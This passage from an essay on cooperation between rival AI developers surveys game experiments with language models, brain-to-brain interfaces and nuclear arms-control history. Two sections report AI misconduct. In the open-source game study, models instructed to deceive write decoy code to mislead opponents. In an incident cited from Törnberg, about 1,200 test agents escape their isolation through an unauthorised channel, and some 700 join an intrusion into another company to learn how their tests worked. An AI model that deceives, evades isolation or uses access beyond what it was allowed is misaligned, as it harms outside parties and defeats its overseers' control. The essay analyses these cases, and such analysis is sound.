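- Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see what a new partner had done recently. In a fuller version, they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
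- Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, and everybody knew its rule in advance.
- Under contracts, players could agree to pay one another depending on what each of them did.

The next table gives average welfare on a scale where 0% means that everyone acts selfishly and 100% means that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Welfare with equal numbers of each model | Welfare after simulated selection |
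|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | not available |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not available |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Payment contracts | 80% | 100% |

The race table from the first section shows how the two most successful arrangements work. Suppose a contract requires a developer who races alone to pay 2 to the one who took care. Each then ends up with 1. These are the same payoffs that made care dominant for two AIs with a common goal, but here each developer keeps its own goal.

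A mediator can produce the same outcome with a different rule. If both developers delegate to it, it acts carefully for both. If only one delegates, it races for that one. A developer then never does worse by delegating, whatever the other does. This is a limited, voluntary merger, since a single agent chooses for both developers, but only if both have asked it to.

The models had to design these schemes themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and the game used the winner. In most cases at least one proposal had everybody's approval, and one good proposal was usually enough. Contracts worked better than mediators, mainly because GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. Players almost always accepted a contract that had won the vote, and their next choice was simple.

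The gap between 70% and 80% is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two averages, so it doesn't show that contracts are better in general. But in these games, players who handed their decisions to a mediator cooperated no more than players who kept control and agreed by contract to pay for bad behaviour. This matters when choosing whether to tie rivals together or leave them separate.

Contracts divided the gains less evenly than the mediator did. Under contracts, the two Gemini models earned slightly more than they would have if everybody had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56% on the same scale and GPT-4o 45%. Under the mediator, the four strongest models all earned between 76% and 87%. A party that is good at drafting and negotiating may therefore gain from contracts at the others' expense, even when total welfare is high.

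For the last column of the table, Tewolde and colleagues began with equal numbers of all six models and, over 1,000 simulated steps, increased the share of those earning more than average. Without an arrangement, this selection removed the more cooperative models and welfare fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it reduced the share of models that had used the arrangement badly, and nearly full cooperation followed. The models did not learn during the simulation. Cooperation therefore earned more than cheating once one of these arrangements was in place, so competitive pressure supported it.

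Repetition reached 99% in this test without any contract, mediator or binding promise. This supports Askell and colleagues' view that ordinary repeated dealing can produce much of the cooperation needed. Repetition also has the least demanding conditions, although the players had to know they would probably meet again.

The models were less cooperative towards a partner who had cooperated in the last round than towards one with no record. Fuller records also produced slightly less cooperation than short ones, though the difference was well within the uncertainty. Knowing a partner's past conduct seems to have helped the models much less than being able to make an agreement about future conduct. Inspection schemes that only publish each developer's record might have the same weakness.

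Tewolde and colleagues also proved that, in theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, except the short form of reputation, for which they proved a weaker result. Everyone acting selfishly also remains an equilibrium under all of them. The large differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used each arrangement, and newer models might eliminate these differences or produce new ones.

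### People who choose their own rules

The models in *CoopEval* could turn down a mediator or a contract, but the researchers decided which kind of arrangement they faced. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 participants chose which of two groups to join in each of 30 rounds. Members of both groups could put money into a common pool, which the experimenters increased and divided equally. Members of only one group could then pay to fine or reward each other.

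At first, only about a third of the participants chose the group with fines. Most of the others switched after seeing how the two groups were doing. By the end, more than nine in ten participants were in the group with fines and were contributing nearly all their money, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

This gives reason to hope that developers will accept some loss of autonomy. But the participants had 30 chances to compare the two systems and could leave either one at the start of any round. A developer deciding whether to merge its AI with a rival's would have neither advantage. The group with fines also had no central authority, since its members punished one another and otherwise remained independent.

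Control can also make people less generous. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one player, the agent, 120 points and let the agent pass any number of them to another player, the principal. Each point passed was worth two to the principal. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a small minimum or leave the choice free. When the minimum available was 10 points, agents gave about 23 on average if the principal left the choice free and about 17.5 if the principal imposed the minimum. Many agents took the requirement as a sign of distrust and gave less.

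Later work suggests that this effect is real but smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. They again found that control reduced goodwill, but usually not by enough to make it counterproductive. In the original study, too, the effect almost disappeared when the minimum was 20 points. In an AI race, a token inspection could therefore probably be worse than none, because it signals distrust without preventing much, while a demanding one can make up for the goodwill it loses. This is only an analogy, because Falk and Kosfeld's principals set a minimum on what agents gave and did not watch them, and a company's safety spending may depend less on feelings than a student's generosity does.

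### Programs and texts that others can read

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that an agent can predict what another will do by reading its decision rule. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, tested whether language models can do this. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with gibberish.

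That is good evidence that the models follow the logic of the code and don't just recognise famous strategies by name, but it falls far short of the proofs that the strict program requires. An error rate of one in eight would be alarming if a developer could lose the race through a single mistake, and nobody had designed these programs to fool the models reading them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied deception in a second experiment. Over ten rounds, they had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code and revise those programs after seeing the results. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead the opponent wherever this would help. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes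 a coin of its colour.

Only the agents told to deceive regularly used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. In one Coin Game, such an agent planned to copy its opponent's helper functions so that its program would look "harmless and familiar". It also planned a decoy function that would appear to make a simple choice, while other functions with dull names simulated the opponent's next move. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the simulation.

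Despite this effort, the deceptive agents did not earn much more than the others. All three types earned most against the cooperative agents, but the exploitation was moderate. The design of the games may explain this. Each program faced a rival that could study it and respond in the next round, so a deceiver had little time to gain from a trick. The result may not apply to a race with one decisive moment, where a deceiver would need to succeed only once.

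When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated long-run selection among the three types of agent, the plain score-maximisers took over completely in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mix. Being able to read code evidently did not guarantee that honest programs would win.

The programs also examined their opponents' code less after the first round. The model had already studied the opponent's previous program while writing its own, and it increasingly wrote rules that responded to past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these programs were simpler and cooperated when the opponent had cooperated. When players meet repeatedly, ordinary reciprocity may remove much of the need for program equilibrium.

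Programs that cooperate only with exact copies are fragile, so in a smaller test the researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that would cooperate with any sufficiently similar program. Pairs of separately written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and once both had cooperated in one round, they almost never stopped. But the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions, so the test doesn't show that two companies' programs would recognise each other.

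*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either share them equally or keep them all. Each player's strategy is a short text that the other player can read. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy implied. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with it in more than 96% of cases.

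Nine strategies played each other in both roles. The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1. Always taking came last with 40.4, because every strategy except the one that always shared took from it in return. Readable intentions were enough to make selfishness the worst strategy here, without any repetition, contract or penalty.

The second- and third-placed strategies both rewarded cooperation and punished selfishness, yet they took from each other because they treated unconditional givers differently. One took from these givers, on the reasoning that sharing with exploiters helps to sustain them. The other protected the givers and punished any strategy that would exploit them. Two careful AI developers could come into similar conflict over a third that shared its work with everyone, including a reckless competitor. In Glass's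 simulations, a population dominated by either strategy was almost equally well off, so the conflict between them was almost entirely wasteful.

Glass compares the judging model with the mediator in *CoopEval* and argues that the judge is a mediator with no strategy of its own, so its only effect is to make intentions readable. But the judge also guarantees that every player acts exactly as its text says, which removes the main reason to doubt a published promise. And it settles some cases that the texts leave open. If two players would each share only with somebody who would share with them, their texts are consistent with both sharing and with both taking, and the judge happened to choose sharing.

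### One reward for a whole team

A common goal should remove the conflict between agents, but it can create a different problem. In *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues trained pairs of AI agents to work together in simple grid worlds. Both agents received the same reward, based on the team's results, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

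When a single learning system controlled both agents, one agent sometimes did the work while the other did almost nothing. The researchers called the second a "lazy agent". Once the first agent had learned something useful, the second's experiments tended to get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the system learned to keep the second agent still. Training the agents separately was also difficult, because each received rewards for its partner's actions and could not tell which of its own had helped.

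This resembles free-riding, but it comes from the lack of a clear signal about how an agent's own actions affect the reward, rather than from selfishness. Unlike a free-rider, who saves effort while the group loses out, a lazy agent gains nothing from its idleness. The problem tends to grow with team size. If ten agents share one reward, and each one's random behaviour moves that reward by about 1 point, the other nine together produce random variation of about 3 points, which makes it hard to detect a useful action that adds 1 point.

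Sunehag and colleagues addressed this by having the system learn to divide the team's expected reward into a part for each agent. The agents still shared a goal, but each now had something like a measure of its own contribution, and the teams did better. A merged AI made up of many agents would probably need similar internal measures. These results don't contradict Dai's expectation that a merger would avoid agency costs, but they suggest that some coordination work would remain even when nobody's interests conflict.

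### What fixed payoffs leave out

All these games had an enforcer that the players could not bribe, evade or overthrow. The software in *CoopEval* carried out every contract and made every mediator follow its published rule. Courts and regulators might provide something close to this for AI companies within one country. Two rival states would have to create an enforcer themselves, and one strong enough to hold both to their agreements would already be a step towards a singleton. The success of contracts therefore shows that agents can stay separate and still cooperate if somebody else enforces their agreements, but it doesn't show who could do that in an international race.

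Domingos and Han also displayed each player's exact risk on the screen, and a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it. Real developers disagree about whether the chance of a disaster is negligible or enormous, and much of the damage would fall on people outside the race. In Roussel and his co-authors' model, whether a state races at all can depend on its view of the harm, so an experiment that fixes the harm in advance leaves out what may be the most important disagreement.

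The players also do not closely resemble the real parties. The human participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, without employees, investors or voters to answer to. The AI agents were language models following a short prompt. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, gives another reason not to apply lessons from human groups directly to AIs. Human cooperation often relies on lasting identities and reputations, but an operator can copy an AI agent, replace it or run it under a new name. A fine or a bad record therefore has little effect on an agent, so Törnberg argues that responsibility has to rest with an identifiable person or organisation. He proposes testing different rules on matched populations of AI agents, which would at least show how far the human findings apply to AIs.

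Finally, players in a laboratory game can't change the game. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. Around 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find out how the tests worked. By the measure these experiments use, the agents cooperated very well, but at the expense of people who had no part in the arrangement.

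## Linking human brains: the proposal and what has been shown

The players in those experiments kept their own interests whatever the rules, but linking their brains might change the players themselves. People who talk about "merging" usually mean either joining people to AI, so that AI doesn't leave them behind, or joining people to one another, so that they stop being rivals. Only the second would solve a collective-action problem.

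### Joining people to AI

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine, and has long presented it as a way for people to keep up with AI. In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called merging "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that if people and machines both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so everybody should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

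This argument is about ending rivalry between humanity and AI. Two AI companies could still each merge their staff with their own machines and go on racing. Altman's examples of a merge range from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and neither would by itself make an AI care about anyone. He ended by calling for worldwide coordination, so he evidently didn't think merging would make it unnecessary.

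Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how such implants would affect a race. If enmity is 0.5 and one team leads by 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If implants raise both teams' capabilities by 0.3, the lead is still 0.2 and the danger is unchanged. If only the leader has them, its lead grows to 0.5 and it can take full precautions. If only the follower has them, it moves 0.1 ahead and the winner's safety level falls to 0.2. Teams would therefore also race to get implants. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect people to be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains as AI advances. That compulsion would be an example of the competitive pressure that Alexander calls Moloch.

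A better argument for joining people to AI concerns control. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts that people can keep collective control of the world without some fusion with machines, and warns that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. If implants let people supervise AI faster, safety work would slow developers less, so they would have less reason to skip it. Nobody has shown that an implant helps people supervise AI.

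### How separate minds might coalesce

Sotala and Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012) is the most detailed proposal for joining human minds to one another. They argue that members of a group often free-ride because each has private goals besides the group's. If their minds were joined, individual and collective desires could become the same, and each member would know that the others were truly committed.

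Sotala and Valpola base their proposal on the ordinary brain, whose two halves communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, they produce two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola reason that connecting two brains would do the reverse, and guess that it would take a similar order of magnitude of connections, "probably at least millions". A direct connection would probably leave one mind with a single focus of attention. They prefer to connect people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) that each person would wear and grow used to before being linked to anyone else.

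They argue that an exocortex could work because the cortex seems to process all kinds of information in much the same way. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the region that normally processes sound, that region developed visual representations. Adults who receive camera images through a display on the tongue first feel tickling and later begin to see.

The next step relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. In this theory, each area of the cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas favour one of them. The interpretation with the most support wins, so the whole cortex tends to settle on the same object or event at once. An exocortex that followed the same rule would become part of the same mind if there were enough connections for the brain and exocortex to influence which interpretation won in each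 other. They would first have to learn what each other's signals meant, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years. After that, people whose exocortices shared a standard interface could link up quickly, much as strangers who share a language can talk.

Even if all this worked, it would not obviously help rivals. Sotala and Valpola's argument about free-riding assumes minds that already share a desire, and they expect minds with incompatible values to refuse to join. Minds can also be wrong about how much they agree. Two that both want to promote communism might coalesce, study it further, and find that one favours Lenin and the other Mao. Before joining, each side therefore has to trust that the other is honest and knows its own preferences. AI developers who trusted each other that much could probably solve much of their problem with an ordinary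 agreement.

Sotala and Valpola add that if minds could run as software, somebody might build a flawed one to join an enemy's group. They also ask whether the military value of coalescence could start its own arms race.

Another difficulty is that the parties to an AI race are companies and states. If the heads of two AI companies became one mind, their boards could replace them with two new heads. A link would have to include everyone who could restart the race, which might mean directors, investors, senior engineers and several governments.

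### What brain-to-brain experiments have shown

Hildt (2019) explains in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* that a link between brains needs two parts. One reads signals from a brain and turns them into computer commands, and the other delivers commands to a second brain.

Animal experiments came first. The review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes one in which electrodes recorded a trained rat's brain during a task and stimulated a second rat's brain, so that the second rat learned the task too. In another, a person made a rat's tail move. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) combined brain signals from two or three monkeys to move one virtual arm. With two monkeys, each could control one direction of movement. The system read from the monkeys' brains but sent nothing into them.

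*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first direct link between human brains, which was tested on six people. The sender watched a computer game and imagined making a movement. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, detected the imagined movement. A magnetic coil on the receiver's head then stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement, and the receiver's hand moved.

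Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, extended this to three people at a time. Fifteen volunteers, in five groups of three, played a simplified version of the game Tetris from separate rooms. The receiver had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but couldn't see the gap it had to fill. Two senders could see the gap, and advised the receiver as follows:

1. Each sender looked at one of two lights, which flashed 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 times a second for "do not rotate". EEG showed which rhythm was stronger in the sender's brain.
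2. A computer sent both answers over the internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. For "rotate", the coil gave a pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a flash of light. For "do not rotate", the pulse was too weak to see.
3. The receiver considered the two answers and chose by looking at flashing lights in the same way.
4. The senders saw the result on their screens and could send a second round of advice.

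The groups got 81.25% of the blocks right, or 13 out of 16, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The software also made one sender in each group unreliable by sending the wrong answer in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers learned to rely on the other sender. On a scale where 1 bit means the receiver's choices matched the sender's perfectly, the reliable senders conveyed 0.336 bits and the unreliable ones 0.051. The researchers estimated that the small sample could bias these figures by about 0.045 bits, which is small next to the first figure but nearly as large as the second.

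Each sender could convey at most one bit per round. The recording took ten seconds and safety guidelines required eight seconds between pulses, so the receiver got two bits in about 18 seconds. Saying "rotate" aloud takes less than one second. BrainNet shows that people can act on information from several brains without speech or movement, but it transmits information far more slowly than the millions of parallel connections in Sotala and Valpola's proposal would.

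The study by Jiang and colleagues also didn't test whether a link reduces conflict. The participants shared an aim from the start, and the researchers paid them for their time, whatever their role or score. The unreliable sender was an honest person whose messages the software altered. The researchers left senders with "malicious intent" for later work.

### Implants in 2026

Electrodes inside the skull can read far more than EEG can. In *The Merge*, a *Life* magazine article with the same title as Altman's essay, Ashlee Vance reports that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant on 28 January 2024. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about it.

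On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin LINK, which it calls the first American pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late stage that produces the main evidence for approving a device. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work, and the new trial is open to some people with the paralysing disease ALS. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) stresses that the implant is not yet approved for sale. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) reports that another of the company's trials, VOICE, turns speech that a patient imagines into audible words. These advances all concern reading signals from a brain, which is half of what a link between brains requires.

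Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. It plans to use ultrasound, which reaches much deeper into the brain than electrodes do, together with proteins that would make the activity of brain cells easier to detect. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* notes that most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a form usable in a medical device. For example, no current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain. Co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take "many years".

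OpenAI, one of the investors, says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because brain interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". It doesn't mention linking people to each other, and nothing in the investment would slow OpenAI down or tie it to a competitor.

Two other projects come closer to what Sotala and Valpola had in mind. Under a patent granted to Neuralink on 17 November 2026, laboratory-grown neurons would sit on top of the cortex and extend into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record their activity and light would stimulate them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The device would work in both directions, and living cells might make more connections than wires can, but a patent doesn't show that the device works.

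The company Aleph says it is inspired by a "telepathic future". Its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) calculates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph's own method would record a million points through the intact skull by tracking blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. So far the company has published a detailed image of the brain's blood vessels, which falls well short of reading thoughts.

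### From shared signals to shared goals

If engineers solved all these problems, two rival developers could exchange thoughts as easily as words. Whether this helped would depend on why they were racing. In the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, only fear of the other keeps each side racing, so a clear view of the other's intentions could end the race. But with the payoffs in the first section's table, seeing B's good intentions would only assure A that it could get 3.

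A link might still help there if it provided decision transparency. But a person's intentions are less fixed than a program's text. Someone can sincerely mean to hold back and then change their mind after a bad board meeting, so the developers would have to stay linked or find some other way to bind themselves.

No experiment has measured whether linking brains makes people give each other's interests more weight, let alone the amount required in the table. Advocates might argue that a deep enough link would carry feelings as well as facts, and that people who felt each other's losses would stop inflicting them. Feeling a rival's distress might make someone kinder, or it might make them switch off the link. It could also help a hard bargainer sense how much the other side would concede.

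Linked brains can work together without sharing a goal. Jiang and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers linked several rats' brains to solve problems, including weather forecasting. The rats knew nothing of the task or of one another's part in it. Lyreskog writes in *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* that the technologies now in development do not seem to require human participants to share goals, know one another's goals, or even know whether their partner is a person or a computer.

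A link that can write to a brain can also manipulate it. BrainNet's receivers saw a flash and could decide to ignore it, but in Rao and colleagues' experiment the magnetic pulse moved the receiver's hand directly, without giving the receiver a choice. Manipulation through the exocortex would be subtler. The device is supposed to join the mind by tipping the balance between competing interpretations, and anyone who controlled it could use the same process to influence what its wearer noticed and believed. Two developers who had linked their brains might then agree only because someone had manipulated the link.

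### Could it arrive in time?

Sotala and Valpola say the remaining technical problem is scaling up. They cite a 2006 study in which a patient controlled a robotic hand through 96 electrodes. By 2024, Neuralink's implant had about a thousand, roughly ten times as many. Reaching a million connections would require three more tenfold increases, which would take about half a century at the same pace. This is a crude estimate from two devices, and ultrasound or living neurons might allow faster progress. But the estimate could also be too short, because it counts only connections that read from the brain.

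Money may speed up development, but people will still need time to heal and learn. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing and commitments for 31 companies that make brain implants or related devices, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain-computer implant trial* (2026), the LINK trial will follow its participants for 24 months after surgery. The trial tests a device for controlling a computer, and someone who received an implant in early 2027 would finish in early 2029. Trials of a link between two healthy people's brains would have to come later, and the months or years of learning that Sotala and Valpola expect would add to that time.

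The AI race is much further along than the technology for linking brains, as the September 2026 calls for a slowdown suggest. OpenAI expects AI to accelerate the bioengineering, neuroscience and device design that Merge Labs needs, and it may be right. But if linked brains depend on help from very powerful AI, they will arrive after the most dangerous part of the race to build it. A long enough pause would give the technology time to mature, but rivals who could agree to one would already have found a way to stop racing without linking their brains.

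## Historical cases: rivals who accepted inspection or shared control

Nobody has merged rival AIs or joined rival minds, but several governments have opened sensitive industries to a rival's inspectors or placed them under a common authority. Their experience helps show why rivals accept a loss of autonomy, whether it ends the rivalry, who gains control and how a member can leave.

### The Baruch Plan

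In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of its scientists feared an arms race with the Soviet Union. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspection would not be enough to prevent one. Their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed that a United Nations authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb.

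The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, license the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. No country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

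Common ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could run uranium plants, any other plant would be a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out what a plant was for, as they would if countries could run their own for peaceful purposes.

It also created a new danger. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but 12 months or less if it seized an authority plant on its territory. Both versions of the plan therefore spread the plants around the world. Oppenheimer's group, which was unusual in planning for the collapse of its own arrangement, hoped this would leave the major powers in balance if the system broke down.

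Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before it could check whether other countries were complying.

The order of steps the Americans proposed was just as lopsided. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages. The United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that his own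 government was demanding to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

The Soviet government also objected to who would be in charge. In a later debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko called the proposed authority an international trust under American control. This was propaganda, but the fear behind it was reasonable. When the Commission voted in December 1946, ten of its twelve members supported Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In an authority with similar membership and no veto, the Soviet Union could expect to lose every important vote.

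Fairer terms might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials expected the US monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

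### Why inspection can make an agreement impossible

In the race table, inspection lets one developer's choice depend on another's without changing the payoffs. In arms control, inspection often does change the payoffs, because an inspector who comes to count missiles may also learn where they are and how to destroy them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

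In their model, one state may build new weapons and the other monitors it. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter secret cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

Some invented numbers show how the two can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 per period and has a 10% chance of success. Success would leave the cheating state 60 better off than if the agreement had collapsed, so cheating has an expected gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. Suppose also that the agreement is worth up to 10 to that state, which it loses if the programme succeeds or inspectors detect it. If inspectors detect an unsuccessful programme with probability *t*, and we ignore the small discount for delay, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring secret cheating is

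10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*) ≥ 5, which means that *t* must be at least 44%.

If the monitoring state would be tempted to attack once inspections could detect more than 60% of cheating, any detection rate from 44% to 60% would support an agreement. But if successful cheating were worth 80 instead of 60, the minimum rate would rise to 67%. No level of inspection would then be both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other. The two states would end up in an arms race or a war, even though both would prefer an agreement that held.

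Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The state would open itself up until the risk of detection was high enough to deter cheating. This optimistic result depends on perfect monitoring being available at almost no cost.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived, which were big enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the office responsible for his personal security, because it had concealed the weapons programmes. Many American officials took his refusals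 as evidence that he still had something to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. That seems too confident, because the American campaign against Saddam, which made inspections dangerous for him, also suggests that the United States might not have been satisfied with disarmament alone.

The trade-off helps explain which weapons governments have managed to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required factory inspections. Britain opposed these partly because it didn't want anyone to find out that its stocks of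 war material were dangerously low. An AI company that was further behind than its investors believed might object to inspection for the same reason.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit missile sites anywhere at any time, but it later realised that it could not accept this itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The two sides eventually agreed on more limited visits for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

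The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the treaty among several agreements that governments have since abandoned, and notes that Russia suspended its part in the New START inspections in 2023. Governments can usually expel inspectors they have admitted, which makes inspection easier to accept but less dependable.

Common ownership under the Baruch Plan would have made violations easier to recognise, but it would have required a foreign-dominated authority to prospect for uranium across the Soviet Union and run plants there. That was probably more threatening to Stalin's secretive government than ordinary inspection.

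### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had a milder version of this problem. Both secretly developed ways to enrich uranium under military governments, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each feared that the other might build a bomb.

Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programs to each other gradually. Their civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, met in 1985 and agreed to cooperate on nuclear matters. In 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney Argentina's enrichment plant, and Sarney returned the invitation the next year. After two more joint declarations, reciprocal inspections began in November 1990, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. A July 1991 agreement created a permanent inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

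According to NTI's summary, that agreement bars both countries from making, testing or acquiring nuclear weapons, and ABACC checks that neither diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. ABACC stresses that the agreement recognises both countries' sovereign right to develop nuclear technology. The two countries gave up secrecy and the option of building nuclear weapons, but kept their plants, research and commercial ambitions.

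Several things made this acceptable. The obligations were the same for both sides, and neither had a bomb to give up, so they avoided the dispute over timing that had divided Baruch and Gromyko. Technical experts had years to get used to one another. According to another article in Nuclear Engineering International, their regular meetings helped turn rivalry into cooperation, and they designed much of the inspection system. Neither government seemed likely to attack the other, so, in terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, what the inspectors learned was less dangerous.

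Argentina and Brazil run the agency jointly, so neither controls it. This works without a higher authority partly because the inspectors have a reason to be thorough. An Argentine inspector who finds evidence of a secret Brazilian bomb programme is protecting Argentina, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International. But mutual inspection gives other countries less protection, because two former rivals could agree to overlook each other's violations. In December 1991 both countries therefore also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Two AI companies that inspected only each other would raise the same suspicion of collusion.

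Some of the trade-off remained. In 2004 Brazil kept its uranium-enriching centrifuges at Resende behind screens, saying it had to protect industrial secrets. The IAEA eventually accepted a compromise that gave its inspectors a better view but still hid part of the equipment. Both countries have also resisted the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access.

The IAEA reports that its head, Rafael Grossi, said at ABACC's thirtieth anniversary that ABACC had helped to end a potentially disastrous arms race. It did help, but relations between Argentina and Brazil had begun to improve more than a decade before it existed. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), writing as ABACC staff, describe it as the result of a process of confidence-building. Mutual inspection seems to have made an existing peace more secure. Either government can end the agreement by giving notice, and neither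 has done so in 35 years.

### Pooling coal and steel

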